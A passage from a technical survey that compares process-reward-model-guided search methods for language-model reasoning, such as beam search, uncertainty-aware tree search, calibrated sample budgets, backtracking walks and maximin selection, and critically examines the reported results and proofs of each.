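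Two features of the comparison make the decline harder to interpret. The best-of-8 solutions had an average of 9.7 steps, so only the longer ones have a step ten places before the end, and these may belong to harder questions. The researchers also define a prefix's value by whether any continuation can succeed, but test the scores against what one generator wrote next. If the generator makes a mistake after a sound prefix, a correct high score looks like an error.

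A better test would use many rollouts from each prefix to estimate its value for the generator, then compare the score with that estimate. It should compare prefixes of solutions to the same question, since a search chooses only among those.

### Studies in which search kept its lead

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, a paper at AAAI 2026, reports the opposite ranking. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained PRMs from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using step labels that several language models agreed on. In mathematics, Monte Carlo tree search did best as the generation budget grew, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When the same methods were compared by running time, best-of-N led at first and tree search overtook it later. The paper gives these results only as curves and does not explain how it counts the computation used by tree search's rollouts.

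Its code results come from choosing among finished programs, so they do not show that tree search would keep its lead on code. A PRM trained on mathematics beat majority voting in 11 of 12 combinations of generator and benchmark. It also beat a PRM trained on code in eight, tied in two and lost in two. Mathematical training therefore carried over to programs, although the mathematics PRMs in the earlier tool-use test did little better than guessing.

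In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested generators that reason at length before answering, using small versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Such models write thousands of tokens with no clear division into steps, so the search scored blocks of 4,096 tokens. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million rollouts by the smallest generator, each labeled only with its final outcome.

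After each block, the search kept half of its candidates. For larger compute budgets, several of these searches ran separately, and a score-weighted vote chose the answer. The test had 120 problems from four school competitions held in 2024 and 2025.

| Generator | Solutions per question | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
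| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | not in the main table | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | not in the main table | 61.0% |

With the smallest generator, more than half of the six-point gain over majority voting came from weighting the votes. Search itself added 2.5 points, or about three problems out of 120. A control experiment gives better evidence that guidance helped, because accuracy was lower at every budget when the program chose blocks at random and everything else stayed the same. Search brought no such benefit when the program returned the single highest-scoring solution, so the benefit depended on the final vote.

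Guidance also made the solutions about 12% shorter. The smallest generator often ran out of tokens before answering, leaving up to half of its solutions unfinished, and the value model had learned to score these as failures. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding reasoning that never reaches an answer, which would matter less for a generator that stops reliably.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search on reasoning models without a reward model, ranking prefixes by the generator's own probabilities. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two prefixes, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B gained nothing from wider beams. Probable text isn't necessarily correct, so these results don't show how well beam search would work with a learned value model.

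### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table's second column shows the share of candidates kept at each cut in beam search.

| Study | Share kept | What the budget counts | Measure | Guided search at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | a quarter, or 1/√N | text, in complete solutions | chosen answer | often below best-of-N |
| Yu and colleagues | an eighth | finished solutions | coverage | below repeated sampling |
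| Cinquin and colleagues | a sixth | tokens, reported but not equal | chosen answer | no significant difference |
| *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* | not stated | generations or hours | chosen answer | ahead |
| Wang and colleagues | half | text, in complete solutions | chosen answer | ahead |

The value-guided search also pruned only a few times per solution. Its solutions averaged about 11,200 tokens, or fewer than three blocks, while a step-by-step search prunes at every line or paragraph. Each pruning step risks losing a good prefix, so pruning less often and discarding fewer candidates each time should do less damage. Wang and colleagues' own tests on one of the competitions support this, since smaller blocks lowered accuracy and keeping half of the candidates beat harsher pruning at all the budgets they tried. The comparison between studies is only suggestive, because the models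 and problems also differed.

The findings on question difficulty seem to conflict. Snell and colleagues found that beam search held up best on fairly hard questions, while Yu and colleagues found its largest deficits on hard ones. The difference between coverage and accuracy can account for this. On a hard question, 32 independent samples may include one correct solution, which raises coverage, but a scorer may fail to pick it out of 31 wrong ones. A search can therefore cover fewer hard questions and still return more right answers. With only one finished solution, coverage and accuracy are the same, and in that setting the search of Yu and colleagues also gained most on medium-difficulty problems.

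Results also depend on how well the scorer's training data matches the generator's output. The value model in the coverage study was trained on output from the generator it scored, and it lost less than the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, although noisy labels may also have hurt the PRM. In the long-reasoning study, search guided by either of two older PRMs trained on ordinary solutions added only 0.4 points. Value-guided search beat majority voting by less with the 14-billion-parameter generator than with the generator that had produced the training rollouts, though the 14-billion-parameter test also used fewer solutions. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), replacing a specialised PRM with Llama-3.1-8B's scores for its own solutions substantially lowered the results of every method tested.

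The choice of baseline alone can determine whether guided search appears to help. Wei and colleagues report gains of 10% to 40% for Monte Carlo tree search on mathematics and programming, but they compare it with greedy decoding, which generates a single solution. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, a 3-billion-parameter model using beam search with a PRM matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets. That may justify using the small model with search, but best-of-N with the same small model might have done as well.

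Methods that use the same number of tokens can also differ in delay and price. Best-of-N can generate all its solutions in parallel, while beam search must pause for scoring after every round. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, argue that the method with the best accuracy for a given amount of computation may not have the lowest delay or price per token. Wei and colleagues propose a standard way of reporting computation so that readers can compare such results.

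## Using reward uncertainty inside the search tree

The searches described so far treat every score as equally reliable. With an estimate of each score's uncertainty, a search could recheck a prefix whose score is uncertain before dropping it, or use less of its computing budget on that prefix. Earlier sections covered such estimates mainly for finished solutions, but a tree search needs one for every prefix, which takes more computation.

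### Scoring again or branching again

A beam search that compares 16 candidates at each of ten steps needs 160 scores from a single process reward model (PRM) or 640 from an ensemble of four. Best-of-16 with the same ensemble needs 64. Four separately trained models also take four times as much memory as one.

Monte Carlo dropout can substitute for an ensemble and needs fewer computing resources. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero on each pass. If the program leaves it on while scoring, a single PRM gives a slightly different score each time, and the spread of these scores is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

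Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, measured how long generation and scoring take. Generating one step, 56 tokens long on average, took 571 milliseconds, and one PRM pass took 32. Generating one more candidate therefore takes about as long as 18 more passes. In the time needed for 64 candidates with one pass each, a search could process about 48 with seven passes each. For a PRM that writes out its checks, by contrast, producing another score takes far longer than generating another step.

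Generating another candidate helps when none of the existing ones is good, whereas another scoring pass helps when a good one is hidden by noise in the scores. Branching achieves little when the new steps repeat the old ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that most continuations of the same prefix on GSM8K were nearly identical in meaning. Their method uses the PRM's scores to decide which candidates to keep, and the variety among sibling steps to decide how many to keep and how many continuations each one gets. With Llama-3.1-8B and a PRM, it cut the tokens that Monte Carlo tree search used on MATH-500 by 38%, while accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. The variety among sibling steps measures the generator's uncertainty, not the reward model's. A PRM can still be very unsure how to score several versions of the same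 step, and generating another version would not help.

### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

The method of Song and colleagues, UATS, spends extra passes only on prefixes that look both unfamiliar and promising. At each depth, the program does the following:

1. It scores every prefix seven times with dropout on, then computes the mean and variance of the scores.
2. It classes a prefix as familiar if the variance is at most 0.003, and as unfamiliar otherwise.
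3. It gives each unfamiliar prefix an optimistic score, which is the mean plus 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K), where t is the step number and K is the number of passes so far. The prefix qualifies for re-scoring if this is no more than 0.04 below the best mean of any familiar prefix.
4. It divides a fixed number of extra passes among the qualifying prefixes, with more going to higher optimistic scores.
5. It updates the means and uses them to divide the next steps among all the prefixes, by the same formula as REBASE.

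A second version trains a small network, the controller, to adjust the budgets, thresholds and temperatures at each step.

The paper's main example comes from a beam search on a MATH problem. The PRM gave a step with a calculation error 0.85 and a correct step 0.76, so an ordinary search would prefer the wrong one. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.03. (The paper's formula compares the standard deviation with 0.003, which would make both steps unfamiliar, so the threshold presumably applies to the variance.)

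In this example, the wrong step qualifies for re-scoring under UATS, but that might not fix the problem. If its mean stays at 0.85, it still gets 61% of the next steps when only these two compete. The correct step gets more only if the wrong step's mean drops below 0.76. If 0.85 is already the mean of seven passes, its standard error is about 0.07, and many more passes would have only about a 10% chance of bringing it below 0.76.

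Penalizing spread by subtracting one standard deviation from each score would have ranked the correct step above the wrong one, at 0.73 versus 0.67. Song and colleagues write that their method can give uncertain steps lower priority, but the formula that allocates the next steps does not include the variance.

### Linear and sublinear loss

Song and colleagues support the method with two propositions. The first concerns a search that trusts a single score. Let ε be the probability that a step offers an unfamiliar candidate, ρ the smallest probability that the search then chooses wrongly, and Δ the smallest loss in the chance of success when it does. After T steps,

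expected accuracy ≤ V(p₀) − T × ε × ρ × Δ

where V(p₀) is the chance of success at the start. With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the search loses at least one percentage point per step. This cannot go on indefinitely. A search that starts at 60% would have a negative accuracy after 61 steps, because the proposition assumes that every mistake costs at least Δ, even when there is no longer that much to lose.

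The second proposition says that an uncertainty-aware search loses at most

2ε × Σ √(2 ln t / Kₜ) + a constant

with the sum running from step 2 to step T, and Kₜ the number of passes per candidate at step t. If Kₜ grows in proportion to t, the loss grows only about as fast as √(T ln T), which is slower than T.

This result assumes that the scores are unbiased, so that averaging enough passes removes all error. But all the passes use the same trained network, and averaging them does not reduce its bias. The proposition also requires an increasing number of passes at later steps. With seven passes at every step, the bound grows slightly faster than T. For ε = 0.2 and ten steps, it allows a loss of about 2.5, which is uninformative because accuracy can fall by at most 1.

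The optimism bonus contributes nothing to the result. It depends on the step number and the number of passes, not on the measured variance. In the proposition, all candidates at a step get the same number of passes and therefore the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't change their ranking. At step 5, for example, seven passes add 0.20 to both 0.85 and 0.76. The proposition shows that averaging unbiased scores helps, which is true whether or not anyone measures their uncertainty.

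In the algorithm, the bonus only affects which unfamiliar prefixes qualify for extra passes. It is zero at the first step, since ln 1 = 0, and increases with depth if K stays the same. This seems backwards, because wrongly pruning a prefix at an early step removes the largest part of the tree.

### What the experiments found

Song and colleagues tested 15 pairs of generator and PRM. The generators had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the budgets ranged from 4 to 256 candidate solutions. They counted 18 PRM passes as one generated step to give all methods the same total budget. The table averages their results over all pairs and budgets. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, and DORA is a search method that spreads its budget over different lines of reasoning.

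| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 10.6% | 64.1% |
| Beam search | 10.6% | 64.6% |
| REBASE | 12.2% | 65.7% |
| DORA | 13.6% | 68.8% |
| UATS, fixed settings | 15.9% | 70.6% |
| UATS, learned controller | 17.4% | 72.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.73% for the last figure, but its own rows average 72.4%.

With fixed settings, UATS beat DORA on MATH-500 in 14 of the 15 pairs. Its average lead was 3.2 points with the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on noisy rollout labels, and about one point with each of the other two PRMs. This pattern is consistent with the extra passes compensating for unreliable scores.

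It is less clear that the gain comes from the variance. In three of the pairs, removing the dropout passes lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1 to 6.8 points, but this removed the averaging as well as the uncertainty estimate. Song and colleagues do not report a search that averages the same number of passes but ignores their variance, which would separate the two effects.

The learned controller's advantage may also be partly due to selection. For one pair, the researchers compared six controller sizes on MATH-500, got accuracies from 84.7% to 86.5%, and reported the best of the six in their main results. The fixed settings scored 84.7% on the same pair, the same as the worst controller.

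### How far PRMs overstate success

A program can also use uncertainty to decide how many samples a question needs, but then the scores must be accurate as probabilities. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM scores with the success rates of rollouts from the same prefixes. Its main PRM was the public 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels.

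Across six generators on MATH-500, the average gap between score and success rate was 10 to 28 percentage points. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, it was 24 to 51 points, and overestimates made up at least 96% of the squared error. The gap on MATH-500 was largest for the weakest generator, as expected, since the PRM has no information about which generator will finish the solution.

Part of the gap arises because this PRM learned to predict whether steps are correct rather than their value. Overestimates that preserve the order of the candidates don't change a ranking, but they do distort a budget that a program calculates from the score.

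To correct the scores, Park and colleagues collected solutions to 500 MATH training questions and ran eight rollouts from each prefix. They then gave the PRM a little extra training to predict three quantiles of the success rate, at 10%, 50% and 90%. The true rate should be below the 10% quantile only one time in ten. If r is the prediction for quantile β and p is the observed success rate, the loss is

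β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.18 when the rate is 0.3 and 0.02 when it is 0.7, so the network learns to err low rather than high. On the AIME problems, the median predictions reduced the average gap to 10 points or less for every generator. Simpler methods, which apply one correction curve to all scores, did much worse on these problems.

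Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, replace quantile regression with an optimal transport method that guarantees the predicted quantiles are in the right order. The method further improved calibration for PRMs that already ranked solutions well.

### A sample budget for each question

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

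N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 7 when p = 0.5 and 44 when p = 0.1. If the true chance is 0.1 and the PRM gives 0.9, the program draws only two samples, and the chance that either is correct is 19%. Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile in place of p, which errs towards too many samples.

The test used C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 samples. Without calibration, the PRM's scores were so inflated that the program drew about one sample per MATH-500 question, and accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. The table shows the results with calibration for four of the six generators.

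| Generator | One sample | Best-of-64 | Calibrated budget | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20 |

On the AIME problems, the calibrated budgets were 91% to 100% of the maximum, so calibration saved few samples. The formula gives the most samples to questions the generator is least likely to solve, including hopeless ones. The smallest Llama model used all 64 samples on every AIME problem and solved about 2% of the problems. Park and colleagues suggest that a program could instead decline to answer such questions or pass them to a stronger model.

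They also prove that if the 10% quantile is accurate, the program succeeds with probability at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The guarantee requires unlimited samples, test questions like those used for calibration, and a perfect selector.

In beam search, the same formula can set either the number of prefixes to keep or the number of continuations for each. When it set the number of continuations, four ordinary generators stayed within about one point of full beam search on MATH-500, using 58% to 99% of the computation. For a Llama model trained to reason at length, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the computation. Keeping fewer prefixes also raised that model's accuracy, to 83.2%. The reason for these gains is unclear, because generating fewer continuations makes pruning milder, while keeping fewer prefixes makes it harsher. Each result comes from a single run, and the search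 scored prefixes only every five steps to save time.

### Optimism for prefixes, pessimism for answers

Uncertainty can be a reason to explore a prefix and also a reason to reject a finished answer. Suppose prefix A has a known value of 0.6, and prefix B has a value of either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. B's average value is 0.5, so a program that has to commit now should choose A. If extending B by one step would reveal its value, the program should do that first and keep A as a fallback. Half the time it continues from B at 0.9, and half the time it returns to A at 0.6, for an average of 0.75.

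Once an answer is finished, no later step can provide more information about it, so the earlier argument for pessimism in the final choice applies. Beam search also can't recover a prefix after dropping it, which is a reason to keep prefixes with uncertain rewards a little longer.

The case for optimism depends on getting new information from each trial. Optimistic rules come from bandit theory, where pulling a slot machine's lever produces a real payout that helps correct an overestimate. In guided search, the feedback is usually another score from the same PRM. If the PRM overrates a mistaken method at every step, optimism directs more of the budget to that method. Rollouts provide better information if the program can check their answers, and a PRM with different weaknesses might also help.

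*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* combines both attitudes in one method. Its PRM predicts a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which works like the number of past observations behind the estimate. The uncertainty is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

For μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.2 when κ = 3 and 0.1 when κ = 15. The program gets both μ and κ from one scoring pass.

The program generates up to 16 solutions in batches and ranks them pessimistically, by average score minus a penalty for uncertainty. It stops if the top-ranked solution's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound. Otherwise it optimistically picks the rival with the highest upper bound, cuts that solution at a doubtful step and samples new continuations from there. Suppose the top-ranked solution has a penalised score of 0.80 ± 0.05 and a rival has 0.70 ± 0.15. The rival's upper bound of 0.85 exceeds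 the top solution's lower bound of 0.75, so the program continues from the rival. If the rival's score were 0.70 ± 0.03, its upper bound would be only 0.73 and the program would stop.

Across four sets of problems that include images and two versions of the PRM, this method was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate than best-of-16 and used 17% to 34% fewer tokens. Without the early stop, it was less accurate than best-of-16 in six of the eight comparisons and tied in two, though it still used somewhat fewer tokens. Exploring uncertain prefixes therefore did not improve accuracy on its own. Stopping early probably helped because each further candidate was another chance for the PRM to overrate a wrong answer.

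Some direct evidence supports pessimism in the final choice. Qiao and colleagues attach several scoring outputs to one network and train another small network to estimate which outputs are reliable for a given prefix. They multiply each output's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is its score, so lower scores count for more. With equally reliable scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and β = 0.5, the combined score is 0.60, while the plain mean is 0.70. In best-of-16 on four sets of problems with images, removing this pessimistic step lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 55.7%, and an ordinary PRM scored 55.0%. These differences are small given that results on single sets varied by about half a point to one point between training runs.

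Pessimism can also guide a search before the final choice. *ICPRL* (2026), a study of physics games, scores possible actions by the mean prediction minus 0.2 standard deviations and uses these scores in a shallow tree search. None of these studies varied optimism and pessimism separately at each stage, for example by comparing optimistic and pessimistic pruning with the same final selection rule. Using optimism for prefixes and pessimism for answers is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

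### Ensembles of PRMs at the nodes

No published study appears to have tested several separately trained PRMs scoring the nodes of one search tree. The closest studies each lack some part of this. Qiao and colleagues score every prefix with an ensemble, but its members share one network, and the main tests use complete solutions. UATS searches a tree, but scores its nodes with repeated passes through one PRM. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses disagreement among several outputs of one network to choose which solutions to label for training. Ye and colleagues estimate uncertainty but leave using it in search to future work.

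The word "ensemble" can also refer to generators. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes LE-MCTS, in which several language models propose steps in one Monte Carlo tree search and process reward models score the results. Using several generators adds variety to the candidates but does not by itself make their scores more reliable.

Separately trained PRMs could correct errors that dropout cannot detect, particularly if they started from different pretrained networks. Compute time is probably not the main obstacle for models that only return scores. Based on Song and colleagues' measurements, four PRMs would add about 22% to the time needed to generate each candidate, compared with 39% for seven dropout passes. A fair test would give a single PRM the same total budget, with the time saved on scoring used to generate more candidates.

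## Search rules that tolerate wrong scores

A program can also change how the search uses the scores without changing the scorer. The search can return to earlier prefixes, keep a more varied set of prefixes, or sample prefixes with probabilities based on their scores instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones.

### A random walk that can go back

VGB, which Rohatgi and colleagues published in October 2025, wanders through the tree of prefixes one step at a time and can move up as well as down. At a prefix p, the program gives each possible move a weight:

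- to the longer prefix p + s: G(s | p) × V(p + s)
- back to the prefix before p: V(p)

G is the generator's probability of writing step s, and V is the learned score. The program stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires. Otherwise, it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. It can only move down from the question and only up from a finished solution.

The chance of going back depends on how p's score compares with the average score of its continuations. If the two are equal, the program goes back on half of its moves. If the continuations average only a tenth of p's score, it goes back 91% of the time. So if the scorer lowers its score only one line after a mistake, the program still goes back to try another step.

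Wrong scores for unfinished solutions need not affect which finished solutions come out. Give each branch of the tree the weight G(c) × V(c), where c is the prefix at its lower end and G(c) is the generator's probability of writing all of c. The two rules above amount to choosing among the branches at a node in proportion to these weights. In the long run, such a walk visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its branches. A finished solution y has only one branch, so its share is proportional to

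G(y) × V(y)

If the program can check final answers, V(y) is exact, and so are the proportions among finished solutions. The scores of unfinished solutions affect only how much time the program spends on them.

Suppose a generator begins with step A or step B equally often, and half of the continuations of each are correct. Both steps have a true value of 0.5, but the scorer gives A 0.9 and B 0.3. A program that samples each step in proportion to its score, without going back, picks A 75% of the time. With a perfect check at the last step, 75% of its correct solutions begin with A. VGB also moves from the question to A three times as often as to B, but it goes back from A 64% of the time and from B 38% of the time. In the long run, its correct solutions are split evenly between A and B.

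### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes an exact check of finished solutions and learned scores that are never wrong by more than a factor κ. For solutions of T steps, the walk then needs about T² × κ⁴ moves, leaving out constants and logarithms. The T² arises because the program goes back about half the time, so it moves slowly down the tree. If the walk ends on an unfinished solution, the program starts again, which raises the total to about T³, or 8,000 moves for 20 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk stay longer at finished solutions would reduce this to T².

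A single downward pass takes only 20 moves, but sampling complete solutions can take far more than 8,000. If the generator gets each step right half the time, as in the earlier ten-step example, sampling takes about a million tries.

The condition on the scores is strict. A κ of 2 multiplies the number of moves by 16, and a κ of 10 by 10,000. A scorer that gives an unusual but promising prefix a score near zero has a very large κ. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that no efficient method would work if only the plain difference between score and value were limited.

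A second theorem requires only a limit on the average error and no exact check, but its guarantee is much weaker. For 20 steps and average errors of 10%, it guarantees that 90% of the solutions an ideal sampler would draw have at least 1/11,600 of their proper probability under VGB. A program would therefore have to sample many solutions and choose among them, for example by best-of-N. The number of moves grows like T⁵.

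### Brackets and test cases

In the experiments, the program stopped at the first finished solution instead of continuing the walk. This saves time but gives up the exact proportions. In the example with A and B, 63% of the solutions would begin with A, which removes about half of the distortion.

In one task, Rohatgi and colleagues used VGB to complete strings of balanced brackets. They trained a small generator on strings of 32 brackets, mostly square ones, then gave it a prefix of 16 round brackets, which was unlike its training data. They trained the scorer on 10,000 completions. No setting of two step-by-step methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, although those methods could use about as many calls to the generator. On 12 other unusual prefixes, VGB's outputs matched the ideal proportions more closely than those of step-by-step sampling, once the scorer had trained for long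 enough.

In the other main task, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a short Python function. The comparison used 1,000 correct test cases from each method and measured only how well their variety matched the ideal. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 (standard error about 8), compared with 92.2 (standard error about 7) for step-by-step sampling. The two methods scored about the same on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct test cases.

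A third task, writing a sentence without the letter "e", needed no trained scorer because the score for a prefix was based on whether it had obeyed the rule so far. A language-model judge found VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the standard method, which never backtracks. These results support the theory on variety, but they come from short outputs and do not show that VGB solves more mathematics problems with the same amount of computation.

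### Keeping old prefixes in the pool

A simpler way to allow backtracking is to store every prefix in a pool and choose from the whole pool each round. If a search generates N prefixes per round, the pool holds only N × t of them after t rounds. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, point out that choosing the highest scores from this pool never brings back a prefix that was passed over. Suppose A scores 0.8, B scores 0.7 and the search can extend only one prefix per round. It extends A, but A stays in the pool at 0.8. The next round will therefore choose A again or one of its continuations, and B will never be chosen, however badly those continuations score.

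Their remedy, subpool selection, draws a random subpool and takes the top-scoring prefixes from it. B is selected whenever the subpool includes B and leaves out everything that scores higher. The subpool's size is the average PRM score times the size of the full pool, so selection becomes more random when scores are low.

They tested this on four sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Subpool selection averaged 54.7% with eight new prefixes per round, while beam search averaged 52.1% with 32 and best-of-32 averaged 52.6%. Subpool selection also generated less than half as many tokens as beam search. Taking the top-scoring prefixes from the full pool averaged only 51.6%, so storing old prefixes did not produce the gain without the random draw.

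### A tree with limited width

Width-limited tree search, which *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* introduced in November 2026, keeps at most W prefixes at each depth. Like Monte Carlo tree search, it averages the scores of later prefixes into those of the earlier prefixes they extend, and it adds a bonus for neglected prefixes. But once a depth holds W prefixes, the search stops extending shallower ones, so new prefixes appear only at depths that still have room.

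For a maximum depth of D and a target of N finished solutions, the tree contains at most

W × D + N

generated nodes. The mathematics tests used W = 8, N = 16 and up to 16 steps, which gives 144 nodes. A full tree with eight branches at every node would have 8¹⁶ solutions, or about 280 trillion. The price of this limit is that backtracking has a floor that moves down the tree. When depth 3 is full, the program can no longer try a new first step, even if all eight prefixes share an early mistake.

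An optional rule, prefix deletion, reopens those places. After the program finishes a solution, it deletes the remaining prefixes that began the same way, so it must try something different. With deletion, the limit rises to 2,192 nodes in this setting. Another option stops the search when two finished solutions agree. The table shows averages for Qwen3-14B, which also served as the verifier, on two sets of AIME problems, logic puzzles and programming tasks.

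| Method | Accuracy | Generator tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 39.4% | 22,100 |
| Beam search | 41.3% | 20,800 |
| Width-limited search | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| … with early stopping | 42.2% | 13,600 |
| … with prefix deletion | 44.9% | 43,000 |
| … with both | 45.7% | 29,700 |

The core method beat beam search by only 0.4 points when both used the same number of tokens. Most of the gain came from deletion. Extra tokens alone do not explain the gain, since a larger beam search with 47,900 tokens scored 40.7%. But the study did not add a similar rule to beam search, so it does not show whether deletion would work without backtracking.

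The paper reports that the program returned to an earlier prefix at least once in 59 of the 60 AIME 2024 cases it solved. This shows that the program often goes back, but not that it would have failed otherwise. Ten of those cases are better evidence that going back helps, because the program finished a wrong solution before finding a correct one.

The token counts exclude the verifier's written reasoning about every step. In a separate timing test with Llama-3.1-8B and an ordinary PRM, width-limited search took 8.3 seconds per question and reached 62.4% accuracy, beam search took 2.7 seconds and reached 56.9%, and best-of-16 took 1.2 seconds and reached 54.3%.

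### Penalising similar prefixes

A wide beam helps little if its prefixes share the same error, as the section on compounding errors explained. The maximin rule of Joo and Klabjan, from August 2026, subtracts a penalty when the chosen prefixes are similar. For a set S of prefixes, the program maximises

Σ sᵢ − B × √( Σ Kᵢⱼ )

The first sum adds up the scores of the prefixes in S. The second runs over all pairs of prefixes i and j in S, including each prefix paired with itself. Kᵢⱼ measures how similar prefixes i and j are, based on the PRM's internal features. It is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones. B sets the size of the penalty.

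The formula follows from assuming that the PRM's errors vary smoothly, so that similar prefixes have similar errors, and that B limits their overall size. The penalty is then exactly the largest amount by which the PRM could overrate the whole set. The program therefore picks the set whose true total is highest in the worst case, which is why it is called "maximin".

Suppose there are two places for three prefixes, X, Y and Z, which have scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. X and Y use the same method and have a similarity of 0.9. Z uses another method and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. B is 0.3.

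| Prefixes kept | Total score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1.58 | 0.3 × √3.8 = 0.58 | 1.00 |
| X and Z | 1.50 | 0.3 × √2.2 = 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Y and Z | 1.48 | 0.3 × √2.2 = 0.44 | 1.04 |

Ordinary beam search keeps X and Y, while maximin keeps X and Z, so maximin still has Z if the method behind X and Y is wrong. Maximin would keep X and Y instead if B were below about 0.17, or if Z scored only 0.5. The rule therefore keeps an alternative only if its score is fairly close to theirs.

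Setting B is the weak point. The theory requires known errors on calibration data, and when there is no such data, Joo and Klabjan instead use the variation among a solution's own step scores. A PRM that consistently overrates a wrong method would show little variation, so the penalty could be too small for the solutions that most need it.

Finding the exact optimum is also impractical, because there are about 490 trillion ways to keep 16 of 64 prefixes. Instead, the program builds a set greedily, with some randomness, and then improves it by swapping prefixes one at a time. This added only about 0.3% to the running time.

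### Maximin results by benchmark

Joo and Klabjan compared maximin with ordinary PRM-guided beam search at 16 and 64 trajectories, keeping a quarter of them at each step. The PRM had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Generator and problems | Beam, 16 | Maximin, 16 | Beam, 64 | Maximin, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.4 | 88.9 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
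| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 88.9 | 89.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

On MATH-500, the largest and most reliable test of harder problems, maximin gained 0.6 to 4.4 points. With Phi-3.5-mini and 64 trajectories, it scored 70.2%, also beating best-of-64, at 65.8%. With the Qwen generator, however, it tied with best-of-N on all four AIME comparisons.

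The abstract reports an average improvement of 17% to 35% over beam search. These are relative gains, and low scores on the AIME sets inflate them. The rise from 4.4% to 8.9% is a relative gain of about 100%, but each set has only 30 questions, so it amounts to little more than one extra problem solved. The average relative gains in the table also do not match the abstract's range. For Qwen, they are 28% with 16 trajectories and 3% with 64, and for Phi, they are 26% and 9%.

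Maximin also held up better than ordinary beam search in the noise test from the section on compounding errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered its accuracy by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 12.7% for ordinary beam search. But the method is sensitive to how it measures similarity. On the same 100 MATH problems, where ordinary beam search scored 76%, Maximin's accuracy fell from 79% to 74% when the program compared the PRM's features by plain distance instead of by angle.

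### Drawing prefixes instead of ranking them

Particle filtering replaces the ranking with a lottery. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, keep N unfinished solutions, called particles. After each step, the program draws N times from them with replacement, and each draw receives a new next step. The probability of drawing particle i is

exp(rᵢ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ)

where rᵢ is its PRM score. REBASE, described in the first section, uses a similar formula but divides the places by rounding instead of at random.

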